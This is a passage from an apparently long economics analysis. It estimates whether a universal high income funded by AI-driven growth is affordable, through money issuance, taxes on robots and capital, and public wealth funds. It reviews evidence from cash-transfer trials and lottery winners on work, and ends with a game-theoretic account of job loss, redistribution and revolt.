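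| Growth in output that year | Most it could issue per adult without inflation | Prices if it issues $12,000 | Prices if it issues $50,000 | Prices if it issues $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,700 | +12% | +56% | +113% |
| 15% | $12,800 | −1% | +38% | +89% |
| 50% | $42,600 | −24% | +6% | +45% |

For example, giving each adult $100,000 adds $27 trillion to the existing $23 trillion, which multiplies the money supply by 2.17. If output grows 2%, prices rise by a factor of 2.17 ÷ 1.02, or 2.13. At today's growth, Musk's plan fails badly, and even a basic income paid with new money would bring double-digit inflation. At 15% growth, new money could pay for a basic income with stable prices, and at 50% growth it could nearly pay for $50,000 for each adult. Musk is right that if output grew fast enough, the government could safely give away a lot of new money.

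The timing of the payments matters as much as the total. Suppose output grows tenfold in ten years, by about 26% a year, and the government issues $27 trillion every year from the start. By the end there is nearly 13 times as much money and ten times as much to buy, so prices are only about 27% higher than at the start. But they more than double in the first two years and are still about 2.3 times the starting level in the fourth, when a $100,000 cheque buys what $44,000 buys now. They fall only after that. Retirement savings held in a bank account would have lost more than half their value by the fourth year, and the savers may not have been willing to wait for output to catch up. The plan works much better if the cheques start small and grow with output.

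The assumption about V is the weakest. During the pandemic, the American money supply rose by about 40% in two years, but consumer prices rose by only about 14% by the middle of 2022, largely because people saved much of the money and V fell. So new money can cause less inflation than the table shows, at least for a while. It can also cause more if people expect prices to double, because they try to spend their cheques before that happens, which raises V and makes prices rise sooner.

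Issuing money would plainly be sensible if weak demand were leaving machines idle. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers who would buy the extra output if wages collapsed. If firms expected too few customers, they might invest less and produce less than the machines allowed. New money given to people who would spend it could then bring idle machines into use, and output would rise along with M. This holds only if the machines' owners don't spend or invest enough of their own income to keep the machines busy.

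Whoever issued the money would also have to stop banks from creating more. Most dollars are bank deposits, which banks create when they lend, so lending as usual would reduce how much new money could be issued without raising the average price. The equation covers only that average, so city rents could still rise.

None of this describes the present economy. BEA (2026) estimated that total spending grew at an annual rate of 8.0% in the second quarter of 2026, while real output grew at 1.5%. Most of the difference reflected higher prices. The agency later raised its estimate of output growth to 2.2%.

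Musk's hope for falling prices also conflicts with his hope that robots will save the country from its debt, which is now more than $40 trillion, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). If output grows tenfold and prices stay the same, incomes in dollars also grow tenfold, and the existing debt shrinks from about 125% of output to about 12%. If prices instead fall by 90%, incomes in dollars don't change, and the debt stays at about 125% of output. To get rid of the debt through growth, the government would have to prevent most of the fall in prices, for example by issuing money.

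Falling prices add nothing to what growth can already pay for, because Musk's two mechanisms, large cheques and cheap goods, are two descriptions of the same growth. If output grows tenfold and prices fall by 90%, a cheque for $10,000 buys what $100,000 buys now, and sending one to every adult costs 8.4% of output, as in the table.

### Taxes on capital and robots

Most other proposals to share the wealth from AI include a source of funding. OpenAI's April policy paper called for taxing corporate income and capital gains more and wages less, and suggested levies on automated labour, as Fortune (2026) reported. This was partly because, if machines replace workers, the government loses the taxes those workers paid just when more people need support. The U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) projected $5.5 trillion in revenue for fiscal 2026, a quarter of it from Social Security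 receipts, which come almost entirely from a tax on wages.

A tax on capital could pay for a high income for everyone if growth came first. If the economy were ten times as large and all income went to owners, paying every adult $100,000 a year would take 8.4% of the owners' income. The rest of federal spending would take another 23% if it kept its present share of the economy. Many people already pay the combined rate, about 31%, in tax on their wages.

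A levy on robots could raise a lot from each robot, but it would take a great many robots to fund a payment to every adult. The robot in the earlier example costs $4 an hour and replaces a care worker who earns $18. With a levy of $5 an hour, the robot would still cost half as much as the worker, so firms would still buy it. The levy would raise $25,000 a year from a robot working 5,000 hours. Paying every adult $12,000 a year would take about 130 million such robots, which Tesla's two planned production lines would need roughly 12 years to build at full speed. A levy on computing power could start sooner, because the chips already exist, but it would also tax uses that replace no workers, such as weather forecasting.

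Alex Bores, then a Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives in New York, proposed an "AI dividend" in April that would fund direct payments and investment in the workforce, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). His memo begins with the condition "if AI dramatically increases productivity and concentrates wealth". Making such a law conditional is sensible because nobody has to decide in advance whether Musk's growth forecast is right.

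### Shares in the companies and public funds

The other approach is for the public to own part of the companies. A 20% tax on a company's profits brings the government about as much money as owning 20% of its shares, but doesn't give it a vote. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI.

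A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June would give the public a 50% stake in the leading AI companies, held in a fund worth roughly $7 trillion, and pay each taxpayer $1,000 a year, according to Wright (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' New AI Bill Would Pay Americans $1,000 a Year*. If every adult got the payment, it would total $270 billion a year, or about 4% of the fund. Sanders expects the payment to rise as the companies prosper, but for now it would be a twelfth of a basic income of $12,000 a year, even though the companies' share prices already assume enormous success. To pay every adult $100,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would have to be a hundred times as large. The companies might also have little cash to distribute while they were spending it on data centres, and the fund would then have to sell shares to make the payments.

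A sovereign wealth fund, which invests public money for the long term, faces the same limit. Norway's is the world's largest, with around $2 trillion for 5.6 million people, or roughly $360,000 each. Norway's rule is to spend about 3% of it a year, which comes to around $11,000 a person. So the most successful fund, built up over 30 years from oil, could just about finance a basic income for a small country. The United States would need a fund of about $81 trillion to pay each adult $12,000 a year from 4% of its value, which is more than all the companies on the American stock market are worth.

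Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has proposed several versions of shared ownership. In 2021 he suggested that large companies hand over 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and that landowners pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash, with the proceeds going to every adult citizen. He thought this could pay each adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. If American companies are worth around $70 trillion, the share levy alone would now raise about $6,500 per adult. It would also reduce existing owners' stakes to half of each company after about 27 years. OpenAI's April paper revived the idea as a public wealth fund that pays dividends to citizens. Mentat's *The robot tax, rebranded* points out that the OpenAI paper omitted the 2.5% rate, which is needed to calculate what the fund would pay.

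Altman has also suggested "Universal Basic Compute", as Semafor mentioned, in which each person gets a share of AI computing power to use or sell. A share would be valuable if computing power stayed scarce, but might be worth very little if it became as cheap as Musk expects. More recently, OpenAI was reportedly offering the Trump administration a 5% stake in the company, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*. If OpenAI was worth $1 trillion, that stake would amount to a one-time $185 per adult.

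Musk prefers direct payments to government ownership. This is a reasonable position, because a government that owned half of an AI company might run it badly or protect it from competitors. Direct payments also suit Musk, because the government could send cheques without touching his shares, whereas a public stake in his companies would dilute the voting control he has fought to keep.

People who live on the payments might well prefer the shares, because a later Congress can cut a cheque at any time and workers whom nobody needs can't go on strike over it. The research group Epoch AI compares basic income with a sovereign fund and with "universal basic capital", in which each citizen owns shares directly, and concludes that either kind of ownership gives people more control than a cheque does. It also describes an extreme version, in which each citizen owns particular machines and can switch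 them off. This would restore something like the power to strike, but it would also let any of 270 million people shut down part of the power supply. Shares are not completely safe either, because a government can confiscate them, though that is usually harder to do quietly than cutting a payment.

### The AI Futures Project's $1 million dividend

A week after Musk's post, the AI Futures Project proposed a payment larger than any he has mentioned. Its *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) sets out Plan A, under which the American government would pay a citizen's dividend, an equal payment to each citizen from the returns on publicly owned or taxed assets. Benzinga gives the dividend as $45,000 per adult in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million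 in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. In both accounts, the payment grows more than twentyfold within three years.

The government would raise the money by limiting how many AI chips and robots could operate and charging for permits to use them. Most of the fees would go to the public. The fees would be large because the limit keeps rents high. If a scarce robot rents for $30 an hour and costs $4 an hour to build and run, the government could charge up to $26 an hour for the permit. Without the limit, the rent would fall towards $4 and there would be much less to collect. The dividend therefore depends on keeping machines scarcer than they would otherwise be, which is nearly the opposite of Musk's plan to make as many as possible.

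Paying $1 million a year to each of 270 million adults would cost $270 trillion a year, 8.4 times current US output. Even if the dividend took half of all output, the economy would have to be about 17 times its present size by 2035. If it grew 2.5% a year until 2031 and 50% in 2032, it would then have to more than double in each of the next three years. The plan does assume growth on that scale. According to a footnote that one reader quoted, world output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s. The plan's figures are consistent with each other, since a $10 million dividend would take roughly two-fifths of American output in 2040 if that output also grew 200-fold.

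The political assumptions are just as demanding. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, allow inspectors into each other's data centres, and put nearly all AI chips under joint supervision. The AI companies publish their research. *AI 2040* recommends these steps and predicts only what would follow from them. Astral Codex Ten explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as they really might. The $1 million is therefore the group's forecast for a course it does not expect governments to take.

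Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, doubted that output would grow by 50% in 2032, especially if permit fees were to pay for the whole dividend. He argued that the economic model moves much too quickly from AI that can perform tasks to robots that are reliable, legal to use and fitted into real organisations. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the plan's defenders replied that he had not engaged with their lengthy explanation of why they expect rapid growth. His criticism was brief, but the robots' test results and Tesla's missed deadlines support it. According to Benzinga, machines would do 85% of all labour in nine years under Plan A. The short seller James Chanos sarcastically called it reasonable that the dividend would arrive at about the time SpaceX was worth more than the world's yearly output.

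### Countries that own little of the AI industry

The figures so far are for the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies to tax. Bangladesh and Kenya, the two countries Ballan asked about, each produce roughly $4,000 a year per adult, as does India. Paying every adult $12,000 a year would cost about three times their total output. Prices are lower there, so a basic income could be much smaller, but even $1,000 would take a quarter of output, more than many poor countries collect in all their taxes.

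These governments can't fund the payments by printing money either. Suppose Kenya printed enough shillings to pay everyone while the robots were increasing output in Texas. Kenya would have more money but no more output, so prices there would rise. The shilling would also fall against the dollar, making imported AI services more expensive. Sanyal's objection is much stronger for these countries than for the United States, particularly if their governments have borrowed in dollars, which they can't print.

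Robots could make the world as a whole much richer but some countries poorer, because cheaper imports may not make up for lost exports. Bangladesh earns more than four-fifths of its export income from clothes. If robots in America could sew a shirt for less than a worker in Dhaka, Americans would get cheaper shirts, but Bangladesh would lose most of the dollars it uses to buy fuel and machinery.

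A country without AI companies could tax what its people spend on foreign AI. If Kenyans spent $1 billion a year on it, a 20% tax would raise about $6 per adult a year. Such a country could also buy shares abroad, as Norway has, but that takes savings that poor countries don't have. Richer countries are better placed to invest. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026), by a British member of parliament, proposes that Britain set up a National AI Dividend Fund, which would help build data centres and share the returns. But the fund could collect only on the part of the industry that it managed to buy or build.

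The remaining option is payments from countries that have AI companies. Under Plan A, the United States also pays about four billion adults abroad an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035, according to Benzinga. The plan leaves China to support its own people because it has its own boom. By 2035 the foreign payments would cost $40 trillion a year, about a seventh of the total paid to Americans, and would be shared among 15 times as many people. An adult in Kenya would receive 1% of an American's dividend, which is still more than twice Kenya's present output per adult.

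Helping the very poorest would cost far less. Some economists think that less than $300 billion a year would lift everyone out of extreme poverty, and the United States could pay that with under 1% of its present output. It has not done so, which is a reason to doubt that it would share a larger fortune with foreigners, who cannot vote in its elections. The Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* criticises the usual proposals for being national and argues for a global dividend. No international body has the power to tax AI companies and pay the proceeds to people in other countries.

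## What people do when given unconditional money: trials and windfalls

Some critics expect people who receive a universal income to stop working, and others, including Musk in 2017, have worried that people without work would struggle to find meaning. Researchers have tested these fears with unconditional cash transfers, which people can spend as they like and keep whether or not they work. In a randomised trial, researchers choose the recipients by lot, so any later difference between recipients and the rest of the group is probably due to the money. No trial has paid anything like a universal high income, so the best evidence on large sums comes from natural experiments, in which events outside researchers' control gave money to some people but not to similar people.

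### The main trials

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Length | Effect on paid work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois | 1,000 people on low incomes | $1,000 a month | 3 years, 2020–2023 | About 1.4 hours a week less |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month | 2 years, 2017–2018 | About six days more in the second year |
| Germany | 122 people on low to middling incomes | €1,200 a month | 3 years, 2021–2024 | No significant change |
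| Stockton, California | 125 residents | $500 a month | 2 years, 2019–2021 | More full-time work in the first year |
| Kenya | About 5,000 adults in 44 villages | $22.50 a month | 12 years, from 2018 | No change in total hours after two years |

The trial in Texas and Illinois began with Altman's worry about AI. He believed that some form of basic income might be necessary as AI replaced people in jobs, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. In 2016 he announced that he wanted to fund a study of free cash. One of his questions, as CBS News recounted, was "Do people sit around and play video games, or do they create new things?" Altman's company sells AI, so he has an interest in favorable results from cash payments, but the trial's results were not especially favorable.

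*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with an average household income of about $29,900. One thousand received $1,000 a month, and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50. Excluding the payments, the $1,000 group's own income ended up about $1,800 a year, or about 5%, lower than the comparison group's. People in that group and their partners cut their working hours by about the same amount.

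The average drop of 1.4 hours a week is slightly misleading, because most recipients probably worked about as much as they would have without the money. The drop came mainly from a few people who had no job. The share of recipients in work was 3.9 percentage points lower than in the comparison group.

People given money in this trial created few new things. They gained only 1.4 hours a week of extra time and used most of it for leisure. They had more ideas for businesses but did not start significantly more of them. The youngest may have studied a little more, though that result is uncertain. Some supporters of basic income hope it will let people hold out for better jobs, and economists whom the researchers asked for forecasts expected hourly pay to rise by about a dollar. Pay didn't rise, and the jobs were no better in other ways.

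In surveys, recipients reported spending about $300 more a month, the largest part of it on everyday goods and services. The true increase was probably larger, because they saved almost none of the money. By the researchers' preferred estimate, recipients' net worth ended up $1,000 lower than the comparison group's. Their mental health and satisfaction with life improved in the first year, then returned to the comparison group's level. Their physical health did not improve, even when measured by blood tests.

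### Why the German results look better

Almost 1,700 people took part in a German basic income trial, all aged 21 to 40 with net incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month (Frankfurt School of Finance & Management). About 140,000 private donors paid for the study (DIW Berlin, *Basic Income Pilot Project*). Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) found in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* that the 122 recipients did not leave the labour market or significantly reduce their hours, and that they gave nearly 8% of the money to charity, relatives and friends. Both the public and academic experts had expected much larger cuts in work, according to WU Vienna.

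The German trial also led to large and robust gains in mental health and well-being, and a stronger sense of control over one's life, according to *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025). Maximilian Kasy, who worked on the trial, and Lukas Lehner report in their brief *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026) that a substantial part of the gains lasted after the payments stopped. They argue that a payment has to be generous and predictable for people to change their lives with it. The German payment was worth between 46% and 109% of a recipient's net income, while the American one added about 40% to household income. But the American payment was just as predictable and had no lasting effect on well-being.

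Disappointment could explain part of the difference. Germans who had hoped for €1,200 a month and didn't get it may have rated their lives lower. The organisers in Texas and Illinois had promised recruits only "$50 or more", so the comparison group had less reason to be disappointed.

The two trials' findings on work conflict less than they appear to, because a small trial can easily miss a small effect. If 60% of people in two groups of 300 would have jobs anyway, luck alone can make the groups' employment rates differ by up to about eight percentage points, twice the drop that Vivalt and colleagues found. The German trial had only 122 recipients, so its "no significant change" rules out a mass exit from work but not a reduction as small as the American one. Kasy and Lehner do mention a small shift towards part-time work. Together with other small reductions, it cost the German government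 about €90 a month per recipient in lost taxes and contributions.

### The smaller American pilots

The same caution applies to most American pilots. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments, reports in *Right on Time* (2026) that more than 250 have run in 40 states and the District of Columbia over the past decade. The pilots usually pay a few hundred people with low incomes, and their organisers call the payment a guaranteed income because not everyone gets it.

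Stockton's trial is the best known. In its first year, the share of recipients with full-time jobs rose from 28% to 40%, while in the comparison group it rose from 32% to 37%. Supporters have often quoted the recipients' figures. The difference between the two increases is seven percentage points, or about nine of the 125 recipients, so it could easily be due to chance. The pandemic disrupted the second year.

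In Atlanta, 300 residents received $500 a month. Mureithi (2026), in *Can political leadership help move guaranteed income from temporary pilots*, reports that they were more than twice as likely as the comparison group to be able to afford an unexpected $400 expense, and that employment did not change. Mureithi concludes that the findings challenge the belief that free money discourages work. They are evidence against a large effect on work, but not necessarily against a small one.

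One of the newest pilots finished in November 2026 in Brookline, Massachusetts, where 53 public housing residents had received $750 a month for a year. Everyone who started out behind on rent caught up, according to *Dozens of Brookline public housing residents got $750 a month* (Mureithi, 2026). One participant bought a knitting machine to help start a business. The evidence comes from a survey with no comparison group, and the participants also received coaching from the housing authority, so we can't tell how many would have caught up without the cash.

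Vivalt and colleagues also describe some larger American trials. In Chelsea, Massachusetts, 1,067 people received $400 a month for nine months, with no significant effect on work. In Compton, California, 695 households received about $450 a month for two years, and their other income fell moderately. The American evidence suggests that modest payments reduce work slightly, and that short or small trials often fail to detect the reduction.

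It is much less clear whether any benefits last after the money stops. *UBI Piloters Network* (2026), a newsletter for people who run pilots, called this a largely unanswered question in September when it announced a randomised evaluation of one programme 18 months after it ended. Older results are shaky too. The American government ran four income experiments between 1968 and 1980, but many participants dropped out or misreported their earnings. *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments* (Dolan, October 2026) reported that a re-analysis using newly digitised archives had overturned the accepted view of how those and other early experiments affected working hours, divorce and happiness.

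### Trials in which people worked more

The €560 payment in the Finnish trial went to people who were already unemployed and replaced benefits of about the same size, so they were hardly any richer at first. But they could keep the whole payment if they found a job, whereas unemployed Finns normally lose benefits as their earnings rise. The trial therefore tested something narrower than whether a basic income makes people work more, although it is often cited as proof of that. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group, but even this small difference is hard to interpret because the government also tightened the rules for other unemployed people that year. Recipients reported being more satisfied with their lives, although most people who received the survey didn't answer it.

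In Kenya the charity GiveDirectly pays every adult in a village, so the trial can measure effects on prices, wages and neighbours. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of the villages after nearly two years. People did less paid work on other people's farms and more work in their own businesses, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. The number of businesses outside farming rose by 25%, and their net revenue nearly doubled. Wages rose, presumably because employers had to compete for the remaining workers. Villagers ate more protein, and fewer of them reported symptoms of depression.

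Some villages got a single payment of about $500 per person instead of a monthly income, and their businesses did at least as well as those in villages promised monthly payments for 12 years. Andrew Zeitlin, an economist who was not involved, called this finding impressive in OPB's *It’s one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023). The result helps to explain why money can increase work in a poor country. A villager who can't borrow may know how to run a shop but have no money to stock it, which $500 solves at once. However, people who got the lump sum had smaller gains in mental health, perhaps because they had risked the money and had no more coming.

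The Kenyan result is fairly typical of poorer countries. A review of 115 studies of 72 programmes found that cash increased the amount people worked on average (reported by Knight, 2026, in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*). But the explanation assumes that there is profitable work people can't afford to start. If robots could do everything, a new shopkeeper would be competing with them, and cash would be unlikely to have the same effect.

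### How much work falls per dollar

Trials last a few years, while a big lottery prize can last a lifetime. Lottery studies also have a natural comparison group, because players don't choose when they win or how much. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) matched American tax records from 1999 to 2016 with state lottery wins and found that each $100 of winnings reduced a household's annual earnings by about $2.30. The reduction was $1.30 for households in the poorest quarter of winners and $3.10 for the richest quarter.

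At first sight, lottery prizes reduce earnings much less than the payments in the OpenResearch trial did. Recipients in the trial got $950 a month, or $11,400 a year, more than the comparison group, and their households earned roughly $3,300 a year less, a drop of 29 cents per dollar received. Someone who wins $100,000 in a lottery earns $2,300 a year less, which over three years adds up to 7 cents per dollar won.

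The comparison isn't fair, though, because the winner saves most of the prize for later, whereas recipients in the trial spent nearly everything as it arrived. Golosov and colleagues also calculated the effect per dollar that a household draws on in a given year, and got about 50 cents. Together, their two figures imply that a winner draws on about $4,600 a year from a $100,000 prize, since half of $4,600 is $2,300. A prize of $250,000 would then give a household about as much to use each year as the trial did:

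| | OpenResearch trial | Average American winner of $250,000 | Winner in the poorest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money used each year | $11,400 | $11,500 | $11,500 |
| Fall in the household's yearly earnings | $3,300 | $5,750 | $3,250 |
| Fall per dollar used | 29 cents | 50 cents | 28 cents |

The last column assumes that poorer winners draw on their prizes at the same rate as everyone else. If they do, they respond almost exactly as the trial's recipients did, and the remaining gap is mostly a difference between richer and poorer people. That would make sense because someone who already has the necessities gains less from extra money and more from extra time. Within the trial, Vivalt and colleagues also found that recipients above the poverty line reduced their earnings more than those below it.

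A high income would put everybody in the position of the richer winners, so 50 cents is probably a better guide to its effect than 29 cents. At that rate, a household receiving $50,000 a year would earn $25,000 less. But people would do a good deal of paid work if employers still wanted them.

Swedish lottery winners reduced their earnings less than American winners did. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, found that a prize of 1 million kronor, about $140,000, reduced the winner's earnings over ten years by roughly 80,000 kronor, or about half a year's average income. Winners mostly worked fewer hours and did not change employers more often. Swedish winners are also more representative of their country's population than American winners are. Many had not bought a ticket, because their bank awarded prizes to some savers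 in place of interest. To compare the studies on the same basis, Vivalt and colleagues counted only the individual's earnings and divided the money among the adults in the household. Measured this way, earnings fell by 43 cents per dollar used for American winners and by 27 cents both for Swedish winners and in Vivalt and colleagues' own trial.

One Swedish lottery comes closer to Musk's idea than any trial. It pays some winners between 10,000 and 50,000 kronor a month, after tax, for 10 to 50 years. The largest payment is about $84,000 a year, more than three times what a typical Swede had to live on in 2000. Paid for 25 years, it would be worth about 11.7 million kronor as a lump sum, at the 2% interest rate that Cesarini and colleagues used. If each million kronor reduced earnings by 8,000 kronor a year, the winner's annual earnings would fall by 94,000 kronor, or nearly 60% of the average.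 The average winner would still do about two-fifths of their previous paid work. This is a rough guess, because very few people win so much, but Cesarini and colleagues found little sign that the effect per krona depends on the size of the prize.

### Payments to whole communities

Unlike a lottery win, a universal payment goes to everyone, so people's spending could create work for one another. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 each. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the dividend began. The share of Alaskans in work did not fall, although part-time work rose by about 1.8 percentage points.

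Jones and Marinescu think two effects cancelled out. Some people worked less because they had more money, but everyone spent more in local shops and restaurants, which hired more staff. The second effect depends on businesses employing people. If robots cooked the meals and cut the hair, the extra spending would go to the robots' owners, and fewer people would be in work than the Alaskan results suggest.

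Iran made a much larger payment relative to income. In late 2010 the government cut its subsidies for energy and bread and used the savings to pay almost every citizen a monthly sum initially worth more than a quarter of the median income. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei, who studied the effect in 2011, found no overall drop in work, though people in their twenties may have worked less, and some service workers increased their hours. But the payments compensated people for steep increases in the price of fuel, so many households were not much richer. *Universal Basic Income* (2019) argues that the payments did not increase purchasing power, and inflation later destroyed most of their value. Iran is therefore good evidence that people don't stop working just because the government sends them money, but it doesn't show much about what they do when they become rich.

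The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, opened a casino in 1997 and has since shared half its profits equally among its members. Each adult received about $4,000 a year in the early years, with no work requirement and no end date. Researchers had started a study of children's mental health in the area four years before the casino opened, and about a quarter of the children in it were Cherokee. The economist Randall Akee and his colleagues used that study to compare families that received the money with neighbours who weren't members. Parents did not work less. Children in the poorest families stayed in school about a year longer, and fewer of them committed minor crimes.

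These results are better than those of the OpenResearch trial, in which Vivalt and colleagues found little benefit to recipients' children. The trial lasted only three years, while the Cherokee payments continued throughout a childhood, and some of the benefits may take that long to appear. But the casino also brought jobs, and Akee's method can't fully separate their effects from those of the cheques.

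### Losing a job and not needing one

Unemployed people are much less happy than people with jobs, and lost income usually explains only part of the difference. Critics of basic income take this as evidence that people need work for its own sake. The standard explanation, from the psychologist Marie Jahoda, is that besides a wage, a job provides a timetable, regular company, a shared purpose, a place in society and something to do.

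Jahoda developed this idea from research she and two colleagues did in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. The villagers had more free time than before but borrowed fewer library books, and the men walked more slowly and lost track of their days. This resembles what Musk feared in Dubai. But the villagers were very poor, and many had run out of benefits, so Marienthal doesn't show what would have happened to them with plenty of money.

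A recent experiment in the same place comes closer to separating the effects of work from those of income. The Austrian authorities guaranteed a job to everyone there who had been unemployed for more than nine months, and almost everyone accepted. Kasy and Lehner report that participants' incomes rose by only €153 a month, yet the programme greatly improved their daily routine, social contact and sense of purpose. The extra money can't account for much of that improvement, so work itself benefits people in ways that income doesn't, at least when they have been unemployed for a long time.

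But the misery of unemployment may come partly from shame, which depends on what other people do. The economist Andrew Clark found that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy when more of the people around them were also out of work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. These retirees had no more work than before, but nobody expected them to have a job any longer, and their satisfaction with life rose substantially.

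If shame causes most of the harm, a universal high income could remove that shame, since not working would be normal. If the harm comes mostly from a lack of routine and company, people would have to find those elsewhere, and some wouldn't manage it. The German retirement study suggests that shame matters a great deal, while the Austrian experiment suggests that routine matters too. Retired people may also be a misleading model because they can look back on the work they did, unlike a 20-year-old who has never had a job and never will.

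Lottery winners are better evidence about people who don't need a job. Swedish winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, so there is little sign that financial independence makes people miserable. But most of them kept working, so they had the routine of a job as well as the money. The German recipients who reported a greater sense of purpose mostly kept working too. Attitudes to work may also be slow to change. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients came to value work more than the comparison group did, and thought worse of people without jobs.

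### A high income for everyone, for life

Each of these studies has part of what Musk predicts, but none has all of it:

| | Do the neighbours get it too? | How long does it last? | Yearly amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch | No | 3 years | $12,000 |
| Kenya | Yes, within the village | 12 years | $270 |
| Alaska | Yes | No end date | Usually $1,000 to $2,000 |
| Iran | Yes | No end date | Over a quarter of the median income, at first |
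| Eastern Band of Cherokee | Yes, within the tribe | No end date | About $4,000, in the early years |
| Largest monthly prizes in Sweden | No | Up to 50 years | About $84,000 |

The universal payments were small, and only a few individuals received large ones. But whether people want to work depends partly on whether others work. A lottery winner who quits his job may have little company during the day because his friends are still at work. If they had the same money, they could quit too and spend the time with him, which would make quitting more attractive. A large universal payment might therefore reduce work by much more than the lottery studies suggest. But employers who still needed staff would have to offer higher wages, as they did in the Kenyan villages, and some people would return to work.

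How long the payments last matters for a similar reason. A sensible person wouldn't give up a career for three years of payments. In the OpenResearch trial, the effect on work grew for most of the three years, then seemed to shrink towards the end, when recipients began looking harder for jobs. They might have worked much less if they had expected the money to last for life.

The trials are also little help in judging Burry's forecast of revolution. The OpenResearch payments did not change recipients' political views or how much they took part in politics. But the recipients had gained $1,000 a month, and most could still get a job if they wanted one. Their behaviour is a poor guide to how people would act if they had permanently lost their livelihoods and were waiting for a government to replace them.

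In all these studies, the economy still needed workers. A recipient who gave up a warehouse job in Dallas in 2022 could look for another when the payments ended, and a Swede who got bored could return to work. Under full automation, neither could earn more than the cost of renting a robot. Trials can measure how people behave when they are free to choose between work and leisure, but someone living on a universal high income with no other way to earn a living wouldn't have that choice. If the payment were too small, they couldn't make up the difference by working more.

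## History and statistics on job loss and revolt

The evidence on whether permanent job loss leads to revolt comes from history, because no researcher could run the experiment. People have lost their livelihoods to machines, slumps and government decisions many times, and most of what followed was social unrest, not the revolution that Burry forecast. The strength of his claim that revolution will come first depends on how often job loss has led to revolution, and on whether the rich agreed to share their wealth before a revolution, after one or without one.

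### Why the rich might pay before anyone revolts

The best-known economic theory of revolution implies that revolutions should be rare. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) describes a society in which a rich elite holds all the power and a poor majority can revolt and seize the elite's property. In most years, a revolution would destroy too much to be worthwhile. Occasionally, perhaps after a slump or a lost war, the poor have a real opportunity, but the elite anticipate this and make concessions to prevent a revolt.

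The elite could also fight, which this model leaves out. Take the earlier economy of 100 people, in which robots produce $100 million a year, ten owners receive all of it and the other 90 people get nothing. Suppose the owners would lose everything in a revolution. With some invented risks, their choices this year might look like this:

| Owners' policy | Cost | Risk of revolution | What they keep on average |
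|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 30% | $70 million |
| Hire human guards | $15 million | 15% | $72 million |
| Share $10 million among the other 90 | $10 million | 5% | $86 million |
| Use robot guards | $2 million | 5% | $93 million |

Owners who care only about money do best by sharing if their guards have to be human, but not if robot guards are cheap. Revolutions have often succeeded because soldiers changed sides, as the Petrograd garrison did in February 1917. Full automation would include soldiering and policing, and robots would change sides only if somebody reprogrammed them.

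Owners who want to share may still struggle to convince anyone that they will. Suppose the 90 have a chance to revolt this year, but fighting would wreck so many machines that output would fall to $18 million a year, or $200,000 for each of them. Over 20 years, a revolution would bring each person $4 million. The owners offer each person $500,000 a year instead, which is much better if it lasts. But the owners will want to stop paying once the danger has passed. If the danger returns in only one year out of ten, each person can expect $500,000 now and the same in about two of the next 19 years, or $1.45 million in total, so the 90 do better by revolting. They should accept the offer only if they expect to be able to threaten the owners in more than about 37% of those later years.

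The vote solves this problem because a poor majority can then renew the payment every year, whether or not it could still revolt. In the example, the vote is worth $10 million to each person over 20 years. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why European elites gave workers the vote rather than just money. It also explains why German workers got social insurance decades before full democracy, even though Germany had the largest socialist party in Europe, while the less organised workers of Britain and France got the vote. German workers were a constant threat, so they could expect the payments to continue.

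Americans can already vote, so by this theory they would vote themselves a high income instead of fighting for one, unless the government couldn't collect the taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the rich will shelter their property if the tax rate goes too high, and conclude that revolution is harder to prevent where the poor gain little from democracy. If AI companies kept their machines in the United States but booked so much profit abroad that the government could collect only 15% of output, each person would get $150,000 a year by voting, and revolution would again pay more, at $200,000.

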